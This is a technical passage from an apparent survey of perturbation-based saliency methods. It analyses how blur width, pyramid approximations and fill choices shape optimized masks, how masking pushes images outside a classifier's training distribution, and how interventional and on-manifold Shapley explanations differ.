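The last two columns show how much the choice of operator matters at intermediate mask values. At $m = 0.5$, the blend keeps half of the original image, so all patterns, even fine ones, retain at least half their contrast. The variable-width kernel at $m = 0.5$ is an ordinary blur with σ = 5, which removes fine texture but barely changes broad shapes. The two operators leave equal contrast in patterns with a period of about 28 pixels.

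Solid objects follow a similar rule. At the centre of a uniform disc of radius $R$, the blur leaves a fraction $1 - e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$ of the contrast. With σ = 10, a disc 20 pixels across keeps 39% of its contrast at the centre, and a disc 60 pixels across keeps 99%. The same ball would stay mostly visible in a close-up but mostly disappear in a photograph taken from further away. A mask could mark the ball in the distant photograph and miss most of it in the close-up, even if the classifier relied on it equally in both.

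Dabkowski and Gal remark that blur does not eliminate existing evidence very well, especially in images with low spatial frequencies, such as a seashore or mountains. Suppose a photograph 224 pixels high shows sky, sea and sand in three bands of about 75 pixels each. After a blur with σ = 10, the middle of the sea still gets more than 99.9% of its colour from the sea. The horizon becomes a gradual transition about 26 pixels wide, but the picture still has three bands in the right colours and order. A classifier that recognizes seashores by this layout could give the blurred version a high score.

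The same blur erases a dog's fur and most of its face but leaves a brown shape of about the right size. The mask then mainly shows where the classifier needs fine detail. If the classifier can still identify the dog from that shape, the mask makes the dog's body look unimportant.

Blur also moves colour across the edge of an object. At σ = 10, a pixel 10 pixels outside a long straight edge gets about 16% of its blurred value from inside the object. If a mask in the preservation game keeps only a red car, the blurred background therefore has a reddish halo around the car, which the classifier can also use. Constant colour and plain noise do not create this halo because neither depends on the neighbouring pixels.

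### How the width changes the mask

With a small σ, much of the evidence remains even where the mask fully replaces the image with its blurred version. In the deletion game, the mask must then cover a larger region to lower the score by the same amount. For a linear score that depends on stripes with a period of 20 pixels, the required area grows by a factor of $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of contrast that remains after blurring. This factor is 1.01 at σ = 10, 1.4 at σ = 5 and 2.8 at σ = 3. If the striped region is smaller than the required area, no mask can lower the score by that amount.

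The size penalty can turn this gradual growth into a sudden jump. Suppose that removing the stripes completely would lower the score by 0.3 per pixel, averaged over whole stripes, that the penalty is 0.2 per blurred pixel, and that the mask is too coarse to pick out parts of a stripe. At σ = 5, blurring the stripes lowers the score by 0.21 per pixel, slightly more than the penalty, so the mask covers every stripe. At σ = 4, it lowers the score by only 0.16 per pixel, so the mask is empty. Someone who saw only the second mask would conclude that the stripes did not matter.

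In the preservation game, a small σ has the opposite effect and allows a smaller mask, because the blurred surroundings still contribute to the score. If the fully blurred photograph already scores well, the mask can shrink to almost nothing. A small preservation mask can therefore result from a weak blur as well as from a classifier that relies on very little of the image.

The way these methods report scores can hide the problem. Fong and Vedaldi choose their starting circle by how far it suppresses the score relative to the fully blurred image. If blurring the whole photograph lowered the probability only from 0.9 to 0.6, a circle that lowered it to about 0.603 would count as 99% suppression. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi similarly rescale the scores in the bar charts of *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* so that the fully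 blurred image counts as zero. Running the classifier once on the fully blurred photograph and reporting the raw score would show how much class evidence the blur had left.

A large σ removes more evidence, but the fill then loses the property that made blur attractive. As the kernel widens, each blurred pixel becomes an average over more of the photograph, until the fill is close to a single colour. Fong and colleagues divide by the sum of the kernel weights that fall inside the image, so in their version the limit is the photograph's average colour. (Without this division, treating pixels outside the frame as zeros would pull the borders towards black or grey.)

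Very strong blur behaves like a constant fill whose colour depends on the photograph. At σ = 10, a patch of sky 50 pixels above a line of trees is almost unchanged. At σ = 50, it gets about 16% of its colour from the trees and the ground below them, so the fill differs from the original and the mask can again create shapes in the sky.

A large σ helps with big uniform objects. The inside of a large black cat is still black after a blur with σ = 10, so a mask that uses this blur as its fill cannot mark the inside of the cat, just as it could not with a black fill. A much wider kernel mixes in the light wall behind the cat and turns the cat grey. Choosing σ is therefore a compromise between leaving large-scale evidence in place and creating contrasts that the optimizer can exploit, and the best value depends on the size of the objects in the photograph.

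### The gradient at the sharp end

The variable-width kernel has a further difficulty, which concerns how the search gets started. Differentiating the striped pattern with respect to σ gives

$$\frac{\partial B_\sigma}{\partial \sigma} = -\frac{4\pi^2\sigma}{P^2}\,B_\sigma$$

The second derivative of the same pattern across the image is $-(4\pi^2/P^2)\,B_\sigma$. The change with σ is therefore σ times the second derivative. Any image is a sum of striped patterns in different directions, and blurring treats each of them separately, so the same holds for every image:

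$$\frac{\partial B_\sigma}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\,\nabla^2 B_\sigma$$

The symbol $\nabla^2$ stands for the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is positive where a pixel is darker than the average of its immediate surroundings, negative where the pixel is brighter, and zero where brightness is constant or changes at a constant rate.

Since the width is $\sigma_{\max}(1-m)$, the effect of a mask value on its own pixel is

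$$\frac{\partial e(u)}{\partial m(u)} = -\sigma_{\max}^2\,(1-m(u))\,\nabla^2 B_\sigma(u)$$

At $m = 1$ this gradient is zero for every pixel in every image. An optimizer that starts from the untouched photograph therefore gets no information from the classifier about which pixels matter, however sensitive the classifier is to them. The blend avoids this problem because its gradient at $m = 1$ is proportional to the difference between the original pixel and the blurred one.

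Lowering $m$ slightly below 1 may not be enough to escape, because the size penalty at first grows faster than the score falls, as with averaged noise. Suppose a linear score equals the contrast of stripes with a period of 50 pixels, $\sigma_{\max}$ is 10, and the penalty for full replacement is 0.2. Blurring the stripes fully would lower the total of score and penalty by about 0.35. But the total rises until $m$ has dropped to about 0.87, so gradient descent starting from the sharp image would go back to $m = 1$.

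On a pixel grid, the start is even flatter than the formula suggests. At σ = 0.2, a Gaussian sampled at whole pixels gives each direct neighbour less than 4 millionths of the centre's weight, so the blur leaves the image practically unchanged.

One way around this is to start from a different mask. In *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”*, Fong and Vedaldi tried random starting masks and masks set uniformly to 0, 0.5 or 1, but got the best results from a disc that suppressed the score. They tested radii up to 175 pixels in steps of 5, softened the edge of the chosen disc so that it would not trigger artifacts, and started from a fully blurred image if no disc was sufficient. They do not mention the vanishing gradient as a reason for starting this way, and it would not have affected them if they used the blend.

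### A pyramid of blurred images

Fong and colleagues start from a mask of all ones, where the ideal variable-width kernel provides no gradient. In practice they approximate this kernel, because applying a different kernel at every pixel in every optimization step would be slow. They prepare a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image in advance and call it a perturbation pyramid. The mask value at each pixel determines a position in the stack, and the method interpolates between the two nearest copies.

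The details are in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation*, part of TorchRay, the software library released with the 2019 paper. By default it uses eight levels, with widths of 20, 17.1, 14.3, 11.4, 8.6, 5.7, 2.9 and 0 pixels. The edited image is then computed as follows:

1. Multiply the mask value by 7 to get a position in the stack. A value of 0.5 gives position 3.5.
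2. Take the pixel from the levels on either side, in this case those with widths of 11.4 and 8.6.
3. Average the two according to the position, here in equal parts.

For stripes with a period of 50 pixels, this leaves 45.8% of the original contrast, while a true Gaussian blur with σ = 10 leaves 45.4%.

Interpolation also restores the gradient. Between the two sharpest levels, the edited pixel is a blend of the original and a copy blurred with σ = 2.9. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is 7 times the difference between these two pixels and stays constant up to $m = 1$. At exactly 1, the gradient is zero because the code has no sharper level to compare with. But TorchRay smooths the mask before using it, which leaves the initial values slightly below 1.

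With only two levels, the original and the fully blurred copy, the pyramid would be identical to the blend. The number of levels thus sets how closely the operator follows the ideal variable-width kernel, and more levels would mean a weaker gradient at the start. The table gives the rate at which the pixel at the peak of a striped pattern with amplitude 1 changes as the mask value approaches 1, for a maximum width of 20:

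| Operator | Stripes of period 20 | Stripes of period 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal variable-width kernel | 0 | 0 |
| Pyramid with eight levels | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| Blend with one blurred copy | 1.0 | 0.55 |

If the classifier is equally sensitive to both patterns, the pyramid initially gives the finer one about 21 times the gradient of the coarser one. With the blend, the ratio is less than 2. A search with the pyramid therefore responds mostly to fine detail at first, and coarse shapes gain influence only as mask values fall. The objective can have several local optima, so this early bias could affect the final mask, although a long enough search may correct it.

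A vanishing gradient makes faint artifacts harder to create. With σ = 10 and a mask value of 0.98, the blend reduces the contrast of stripes with a period of 20 pixels by 2%, while the ideal variable-width kernel reduces it by only 0.2%. A mask close to 1 everywhere, like the barely visible one that hid a tabby cat from the classifier, would therefore have far less effect with the variable-width kernel. The blend loses most of this protection but gives the optimization a usable gradient at the start.

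### Widths in use

Researchers usually choose the blur width by judgement and habit. Fong and Vedaldi justify σ = 10 only by noting that it blurs the image significantly. Dabkowski and Gal use the same value and describe it as a strong blur. For the 2019 method, neither the paper nor its supplement gives $\sigma_{\max}$, so the value of 20 comes from the code.

| Source | Blur operator | Width in pixels | Period at which half the contrast survives |
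|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | Variable width as printed, possibly a blend in practice | 10 | 53 |
| Dabkowski and Gal | Blend | 10 | 53 |
| Kang and colleagues | Blend | 5, with a kernel 11 pixels wide | about 17 |
| Facebook (TorchRay) | Pyramid with eight levels | 20 | 107 |

The strength of the blur can depend on the size of the kernel as well as on the Gaussian's width, σ. Kang and colleagues use σ = 5 but a kernel only 11 pixels wide, which cuts off the Gaussian one standard deviation from its center. The truncated kernel has a standard deviation of about 2.9 pixels. For stripes with a period of 20 pixels, it leaves 63% of the contrast, whereas a full Gaussian with σ = 5 would leave 29%.

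TorchRay's main function lets the user set the number of levels but not the maximum width, which is 20 unless the user changes the code. The width also stays at 20 for larger images. Doubling a photograph's resolution makes every object cover twice as many pixels in each direction, so a blur with σ = 20 then blurs the objects only as much as σ = 10 did before.

These values are separate from the widths of the Gaussians that smooth the mask. Fong and Vedaldi, for example, smooth their enlarged mask with a Gaussian of width 5, which affects the mask's outline but not how strongly the fill blurs the image.

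### Measured effects of the width

Only one published comparison seems to have varied the width and examined how the masks change. Bansal and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method and ran it with blur radii of 5, 10 and 30, leaving the other settings at their defaults. Their radius corresponds to σ, with the same default of 10. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 networks and a "robust" version of each, trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels.

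As the blur radius increased, the masks for the ordinary ResNet-50 tended to become noisier and sparser, while those for the robust version gradually became smoother and more localized. In a photograph that the ordinary network labelled "match stick", for example, the marked areas became more scattered as the blur grew stronger.

The sparser masks fit the calculation above, since a stronger blur removes more evidence per pixel and a smaller region is enough. The noise fits the concern about artifacts, since a wider kernel makes the fill differ from the original in more places. An ordinary classifier reacts to small patterns drawn there, but a robust one has learned to ignore many of them. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation, though they could have checked whether the scattered areas still lower the score under a different fill.

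They also measured how much the blur radius affects Insertion, a common quality score that tracks the class probability as pixels return to a blank image in the order given by the mask. They averaged the score over all images at each setting, then computed the standard deviation of these averages across settings. This deviation was 16.6 times as large for the blur radius as for the random seed, and 74 times as large for the number of optimization steps. These ratios depend on the ranges tested, and the step counts included an extreme value of 10 alongside 150, 300 and 450.

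The large effect of the number of steps makes the result for the radius harder to interpret. If the search has not settled after the default 300 steps, two masks with different radii may differ partly because their searches were at different stages. For the robust networks, the search converged within about 10 steps, so their masks should be less affected. The finding that these masks are smoother at larger radii is therefore the easier of the two to interpret, but few people use robust classifiers. The robust ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 56%, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

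Bansal and colleagues used a blend with one blurred copy, so their results do not carry over directly to the pyramid. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the pyramid or tested whether its early bias toward fine detail is still visible in the finished masks.

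## Whether masked images fall outside the training distribution

A single score cannot show whether a classifier is responding to the lost content or to the masking itself, but the pattern of predictions across many images can help.

If a prediction changes because content is missing, a classifier that no longer recognizes a flatworm should choose something similar, such as a sea slug, or something else that is still visible. Removing unimportant background should change the prediction very little. If predictions for all kinds of photographs instead shift towards the same few unrelated classes, the likely cause is the masking itself, since that is all the photographs share. Predictions that often change when only unimportant regions are missing also suggest that the masking is the cause.

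Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias: the way a method represents missing regions shifts the predictions, over and above any loss of content. One way to measure it is to compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after masking. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the formula

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q(c)\,\log\frac{q(c)}{p(c)}$$

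where $p(c)$ is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q(c)$ is the share of masked images. If a classifier labels half of a set of brain scans "healthy" and half "tumor", but labels 80% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.19 with natural logarithms. The formula only compares totals, though. If masking turned every "tumor" into "healthy" and every "healthy" into "tumor", the bias would be 0, so it is also necessary to look at individual predictions.

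### Black patches and dropped tokens

Jain and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and divided each into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They then removed more and more patches, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first.

They painted the patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and left them out for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A vision transformer turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so a patch can be dropped without replacing it, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

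ResNet-50 mostly predicted a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, when half of the patches were blacked out at random. A photograph covered in black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the classifier seems to have responded to the pattern of the mask. ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes.

ResNet-50 also flipped its predictions quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. Jain and colleagues plot the results without giving exact figures, but their curves show ViT-S flipping its predictions much more slowly. They ranked the patches with a saliency map from a standard ResNet-50 and used the same ranking for both models. If this ranking favoured either model, it should have been ResNet-50, since the patches removed first were those that mattered least to a network of that kind.

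When an image's prediction changed, they also measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which "flatworm" is closer to "sea slug" than to "crossword puzzle". With 25% of the image (49 patches) removed, ResNet-50's new predictions were mostly irrelevant to the photograph, while ViT-S still tended to choose related classes.

A similar effect appeared in ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes. It also appeared when the masks were made of irregular regions that follow the colours in the image instead of square patches. Patches of up to 56 by 56 pixels still caused the bias, but it was weaker for very large ones.

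Jain and colleagues also tried a mask that someone might use in practice. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection with labelled objects, and checked whether the predictions for all other objects stayed the same. The predictions changed more often for the ResNet with black fills than for the transformer with dropped tokens. Some changes may be legitimate, because a person on a beach is evidence for a surfboard, but the two models lost roughly the same content, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

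The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. To separate their effects, an appendix also tests ViT-S with blacked-out patches. This caused far less bias than blacking out patches for ResNet-50, but more than dropping the tokens. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself.

Masking can also distort a transformer's predictions, however. Sridhar and colleagues fine-tuned a larger transformer on medical images and replaced patches with black. On brain scans, its predictions shifted towards "healthy" while the tumor was still visible, even when the researchers did not mask the central patches, where a tumor was most likely to be. A doctor using such a mask might conclude that a patch of ordinary tissue was the main evidence for the tumor.

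### Retraining with masked images

Some of ResNet-50's changed predictions could be due to lost content even when only unimportant patches are missing, since a saliency map is a rough guide to importance. To check this, Jain and colleagues retrained both models with a random half of the patches removed from the training images. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, while the retrained ViT-S behaved almost like the original.

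This is strong evidence that the original ResNet-50 was reacting to the black patches. The masked images contained enough information for a network with the same architecture to keep its prediction, provided it had seen such images in training. But the retrained network has different weights and may use different evidence, so its masks may not explain the original network. Later methods that adapt models share this limitation.

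### What the bias does to explanations

LIME, a widely used explanation method, blacks out or recolours many random combinations of image patches. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class score based on which patches are left unchanged, and uses each patch's weight as its importance.

Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 combinations per image and 8 fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the sets of most important patches by Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random sets of 20 patches out of 196 would share about 2 patches, a similarity of roughly 0.05. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different fill colours agreed little more than random ones.

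This disagreement could have causes other than the models' reactions to off-distribution inputs. Even the linear three-pixel classifier in the section on constant fills got a different mask for each fill colour. The 8 colours are also extreme, and two similar greys would probably produce less disagreement. ViT-S with dropped tokens gives perfect agreement only because it has no fill to vary, so this agreement does not show that its explanations are correct.

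A second experiment gives clearer evidence of bias. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that an explanation ranked highest and counted how many predictions stayed the same. They tested ResNet-50 with its own LIME explanations, those of a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, those of ViT-S, and random rankings. All four changed its predictions at about the same rate. When they tested ViT-S, its own explanations changed its predictions fastest and the random rankings had little effect. After they retrained ResNet-50 with masked images, its own explanations also changed its predictions faster than the others did.

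### Blur and noise as fills

Changing the colour of the patches did not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 experiments using the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image, and noise with a random colour for each pixel. All three gave results close to those for black patches. Noise avoids a uniform square, but a square of coloured static is no more like the photographs the classifier was trained on.

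Blur reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Jain and colleagues note that a person can still roughly guess the label of some of their fully blurred images. They used σ = 10 but truncated the kernel at 21 pixels, much as Kang and colleagues did with theirs. Truncation reduced the effective width to about 5.6 pixels, making the blur considerably weaker than a full Gaussian blur with σ = 10.

The lower bias could therefore mean that blurred patches resemble the classifier's training images more closely, or that the classifier can still recognize what is behind the blur. Both probably contribute. A stronger blur would remove more of the content but also look less like the original photograph, and every test of a mask involves this trade-off.

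### Whole images with blur or noise

There is more data on how classifiers respond when blur or noise covers the entire image. The standard benchmark is ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. The table shows accuracy on a 100-class version, as reported in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026). The paper compares DeiT-S, an established vision transformer, with a new "foveated" one that selects which patches to process.

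| Model and corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, defocus blur | 63.5% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 34.0% | 25.9% |
| DeiT-S, Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.1% | 57.2% | 38.3% | 16.1% |
| Foveated model, defocus blur | 64.9% | 57.1% | 41.8% | 29.9% | 20.9% |
| Foveated model, Gaussian noise | 76.1% | 70.9% | 60.3% | 42.0% | 18.2% |

Both models perform better with mild noise than with mild blur, but worse with the strongest noise than with the strongest blur. The noise and blur levels do not share a common scale, so this does not establish which fill is safer. The foveated model performs better than DeiT-S at every noise level but worse with strong blur, so a model that is robust to one fill may not be robust to the other.

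Whether a fill falls outside the training distribution also depends on the training images. *AgroVisNet* (2026) introduces a small convolutional network for identifying plant diseases, with 99.57% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy stays above 90% for the first four levels of Gaussian blur and falls to 64% at the fifth. With noise, accuracy is 67% at the third level and 20% at the fifth. The paper attributes the drop under noise to training photographs that were taken under controlled lighting and had no strong sensor noise. For this network, a noise fill would probably be much further from the training distribution than mild blur.

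CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, has a similar weakness to noise. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly lowers its accuracy from the third level of corruption on. Only Gaussian noise and shot noise, the grain of a photograph taken in low light, caused consistent drops across versions of the model. The experiments leave out the fifth level because the corruption often hides the object, so low accuracy there could reflect lost content as much as an unfamiliar image.

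Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that blurred and noisy images are no longer outside the training distribution for models trained on huge, largely unfiltered collections of web images, because such images are common on the web. They found close matches for ImageNet-C's corruptions in LAION-400M, one of these collections. They also measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the image features of two datasets and is lower when the datasets are more similar. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark, LAION-C, which uses more artificial distortions.

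One of those distortions draws hundreds of overlapping squares, circles and stars over the photograph, so it resembles a masked image more closely than uniform blur does. With only 16 classes to choose from, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 21% right on average. The best model, a large transformer from the EVA family, got 81%, and the best human observer got 40%. Li and colleagues suggest that such models benefit from training with partly hidden images and also use whatever background is still visible. A classifier with the right training can therefore handle images that look bizarre to people.

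They also used fine-tuning to check how much information remained in the distorted images. A large transformer correctly classified 19% of photographs redrawn as short, bent vertical strokes at the strongest level. Fine-tuning it on images with LAION-C's distortions raised this to 90%. Most of its original errors were therefore not due to missing information, although the fine-tuned model may have learned to use features that a person would not.

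These results do not carry over directly to masks. A blur mask creates an outline between sharp and blurred regions, which a uniformly blurred photograph lacks, and a noise fill replaces the original pixels, whereas ImageNet-C adds noise to them. It also matters which region is blurred. A sharp animal against a blurred background, as in the preservation game, resembles an ordinary portrait with a shallow depth of field, while the deletion game's blurred animal in sharp surroundings is much less common. A model familiar with one corruption may not handle another much better. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) notes that models trained on particular corruptions can overfit to them, and describes a successor to ImageNet-C with 10 new corruptions.

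### Why optimized masks may be worse than random ones

The patches behind the drift, flip and WordNet results were random or followed a fixed saliency ranking. No search chose them for their effect on the score. An optimizer does choose patches this way, so it can combine effects that would mostly cancel out in a random mask.

Suppose a mask has 28 by 28 cells, like Fong and Vedaldi's, and replacing any one cell changes the score by 0.001 for reasons unrelated to its content. Half of the replacements raise the score and half lower it. A random mask that has a 50% chance of replacing each cell then changes the score by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.014. In the deletion game, an optimizer can select only the 392 cells whose replacement lowers the score, for a total drop of 0.39. In the preservation game, it can select the cells whose replacement raises it.

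An experiment with random masks could easily miss a reaction of 0.014, but the optimizer turns the same small reactions into a drop that looks like important evidence. Forcing neighbouring cells to share a value makes the drop smaller, because their reactions partly cancel. If the cells are grouped into 4-by-4 blocks and the upward and downward reactions are randomly scattered, the best mask lowers the score by only about 0.08, which is still more than five times the standard deviation for random masks. Real networks do not simply add up such reactions, but the example shows why a low bias under random masking does not guarantee a low bias in an optimized mask.

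Unlike all-or-nothing patches, optimization also produces partly blended images, such as a hallway with a half-transparent person in it. The optimizer evaluates many such images before reaching the final mask, even if that mask contains few intermediate values.

Fong and colleagues discourage intermediate values with their area constraint. They sort the mask values and penalize the squared differences from a target list of zeros followed by ones. For a mask of four pixels that should keep one quarter of the image, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). Setting all four values to 0.25 gives the right total area but a penalty of 0.75, while a mask that keeps exactly one pixel has no penalty. The finished masks are therefore close to binary, but their edges are soft because the method also requires smoothness.

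Jain and colleagues ran one experiment with optimized masks. They adapted Fong and Vedaldi's deletion method to ResNet-50, using one mask value per patch and a black fill with a little noise. When they then blacked out the patches the masks marked as most important, the predictions flipped no faster than with random patches.

This does not prove that the masks were meaningless, because the test used black patches, and ResNet-50 changes its predictions quickly no matter which patches are black. A good mask could have failed the test along with a bad one, just as LIME's explanations did. The experiment also used a coarse grid and no blur, so it is weak evidence about the smooth masks with blurred fills that Fong and colleagues optimize.

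Smooth, optimized masks may have some advantages over random patches. They usually replace a few large regions instead of many small squares, and the bias was weaker for very large patches. Blur also caused less bias than the other fills. The selection effect works in the opposite direction, and the patch experiments cannot show whether it outweighs these advantages, because they did not measure drift or flips for such masks.

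### The porcupine that scores higher with less of the image

The porcupine photograph from Fong and colleagues scores higher with about 15% of the image kept and the rest blurred, which shows how hard it is to interpret a single optimized mask.

Blurring the surroundings may have removed competing evidence, such as branches or grass, in which case the mask shows something true about how the classifier treats the original photograph. Or the result may be an artifact, because the blurred surroundings, or the edge between sharp and blurred regions, added evidence for "porcupine".

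Fong and colleagues use VGG-16's raw class score instead of the softmax probability, so a fall in another class's score cannot explain the increase in the porcupine score. If competing evidence was responsible, it must have lowered the porcupine score directly.

The comparison cannot settle the matter beyond that. Suppose the raw score was 20 for the whole photograph and 22 for the masked one. The sharp surroundings may have lowered the score by 2 while the blurred ones have no effect, or the blurred surroundings may raise it by 2 while the sharp ones had no effect. The scores would be the same in either case, or if both effects contributed to the difference.

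In a second measurement on the same photograph, the optimized region covers about 20% of the image, and blurring only that region lowers the score about as much as blurring everything. Once the important parts of the porcupine are blurred, it therefore makes little difference whether the surroundings are sharp. The surroundings seem to matter mainly when the porcupine is visible, so neither account can be as simple as the surroundings adding or subtracting a fixed amount of evidence.

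An artifact is more plausible for an optimized mask than for a random one. The optimizer searched for the highest-scoring region at each area, regardless of whether the score came from real evidence or from a helpful reaction to blur. But the search would also have found any competing evidence, so it makes both explanations more plausible.

Fong and colleagues expected that hiding evidence could only lower the score, and they tested this on ImageNet's validation set. For 98.45% of the images, larger preserved regions never scored lower than smaller ones. However, the test only included regions smaller than the first one to match the score of the whole photograph. It therefore doesn't measure how often a masked image scores higher than the original, and it doesn't show that the porcupine is a rare exception.

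The test is also easy to pass. The standard areas were 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. If a 10% region already matches the original score, only the 5% region is left, with nothing to compare it with. If the first match is at 20%, the only comparison is between the 5% and 10% regions. The optimizer can also select which pixels to add as the area grows, so it can often leave out those that would lower the score.

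## Whether responses to unnatural images count as the model's evidence

Suppose a mask over a dog's head makes the score for "dog" collapse. Most people would conclude that the classifier relied on the head when it labelled the original photograph. The objection to this conclusion has three steps:

1. Training constrains the classifier's scores only on natural images and on images close to them.
2. A partly masked image is not close to any natural image.
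3. The score of the masked image may therefore not show what the classifier relied on for the original.

Some researchers dispute that masked images are far from natural ones. Blurred photographs are common on the web, and generated fills or retraining can narrow the gap further. The deeper disagreement is over whether the score a classifier returns for a masked image belongs in an explanation, however strange the image is.

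### Two models that agree on every natural image

Suppose a dataset contains only two-pixel images, half of them (0, 0) and half (1, 1). Model A outputs the value of pixel 1 and model B outputs the value of pixel 2. Because the two pixels are always equal in the data, no test on natural images can tell the models apart.

| Edit to the image (1, 1) | Resulting image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
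| None | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Replace pixel 2 with 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Replace pixel 1 with 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Replace either pixel with a value drawn from the data, given the other | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Filling a pixel with 0 shows which pixel each model uses, but only with images that never occur. A fill drawn from the data has to match the remaining pixel, so it puts the 1 back and neither model's output changes.

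With a fill of 0 and a penalty of 0.2 per deleted pixel, the deletion game marks pixel 1 for A and pixel 2 for B. With the fill drawn from the data, deleting one pixel adds a penalty of 0.2 without lowering the average score. Deleting both lowers the average score to 0.5 and adds a penalty of 0.4, for a total of 0.9 compared with 1 for the intact image, so the mask marks both pixels for both models. In the preservation game, keeping either pixel is equally good, so the optimizer's choice is arbitrary.

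A and B at least give sensible outputs on (1, 0). Model C, which outputs $-9x_1 + 10x_2$, also matches them on all the data, but replacing pixel 2 with 0 changes its output from 1 to −9, and replacing pixel 1 instead changes it to 10. The data cannot rule out models like C, and the objection is mainly about them.

### Explaining the function as computed

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the main argument against the objection's conclusion. They distinguish the true features of an object from the values fed into the algorithm. Two pixels may always match in photographs because they show the same surface, but anyone can change the input value for one without changing the other. The inputs cause the output, so the way to find out what an input does is to set it to another value.

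Their paper is about Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which features can be added. This requires the model's output when only some features are known. Optimized masks require the same thing, so the argument also applies to them. The interventional version draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. The on-manifold version, also called conditional or observational, draws only values that fit the known ones.

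For model A at (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional version gives all of this 0.5 to pixel 1. The on-manifold version gives 0.25 to each pixel, although A does not use pixel 2. Janzing and colleagues consider this a basic error.

They also compared the two versions on linear functions, taking a feature's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. The interventional values were closer to the true contributions on both simulated data and smartphone sensor data. But a linear function follows the same rule everywhere, so the experiment cannot show how the method performs on a network that behaves erratically far from the data, such as one that mistakes black patches for a crossword puzzle.

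The argument also does not support any particular fill. Janzing and colleagues accept that asking what an input is responsible for makes sense only after specifying what it should be instead. They also limit their claim to the algorithm's inputs and output, leaving aside causes in the world.

### Using only inputs the data could produce

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, accept the objection in full and conclude that explanations should avoid unnatural inputs. They point out that if the data always satisfy a constraint such as $x_1 - x_2 = 0$, adding any multiple of $x_1 - x_2$ to a model's formula changes none of its predictions on the data. Models B and C are model A with such a multiple added. The three models have different interventional explanations but identical on-manifold explanations.

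At (1, 1), Model C's output is only 0.5 above average, but its interventional values are −4.5 for pixel 1 and 5 for pixel 2. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland opposed interventional values in risk management because these values are implausibly large for highly correlated features.

Frye and colleagues also show how someone could exploit a model's freedom to behave differently on inputs unlike the data. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on changes in its output when only the person's sex changes. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the on-manifold values stayed similar. A defender of the interventional version could correctly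 answer that the new network ignores the entry for sex and that any remaining bias comes through features correlated with it, but this doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions are biased.

Another of their experiments used synthetic data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden value. In outliers, the first five readings came from the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a detector flagged an outlier should therefore rank those five highest. Interventional explanations failed in about a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while on-manifold explanations failed far less often.

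Frye and colleagues attribute these errors to uncontrolled model behaviour outside the data. However, combining readings from different data points creates new outliers, which the detector correctly flags. The combination introduces the evidence, much as a green fill introduces evidence for grass. An explanation can therefore be misleading even when the classifier handles strange inputs perfectly.

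Frye and colleagues concede that on-manifold values measure dependence on a feature's information, not on the feature as it appears in the model's formula. They also show that, for a perfect classifier, the on-manifold score for a visible region $x_S$ becomes $p(y \mid x_S)$, the true probability of the label given that region, which depends only on the data. In an experiment on predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, the on-manifold values for one model agreed with those from training a separate model on every combination of features. For a mask, this would mean that the more accurate the classifier, the more the mask describes photographs in general rather than that particular classifier.

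Covert and colleagues give a different reason for averaging over values that fit the visible features. They argue that no other way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Averaging this way makes the predictions from different sets of features consistent with one another, but it does not show which pixels the classifier uses.

### When the answer depends on the purpose

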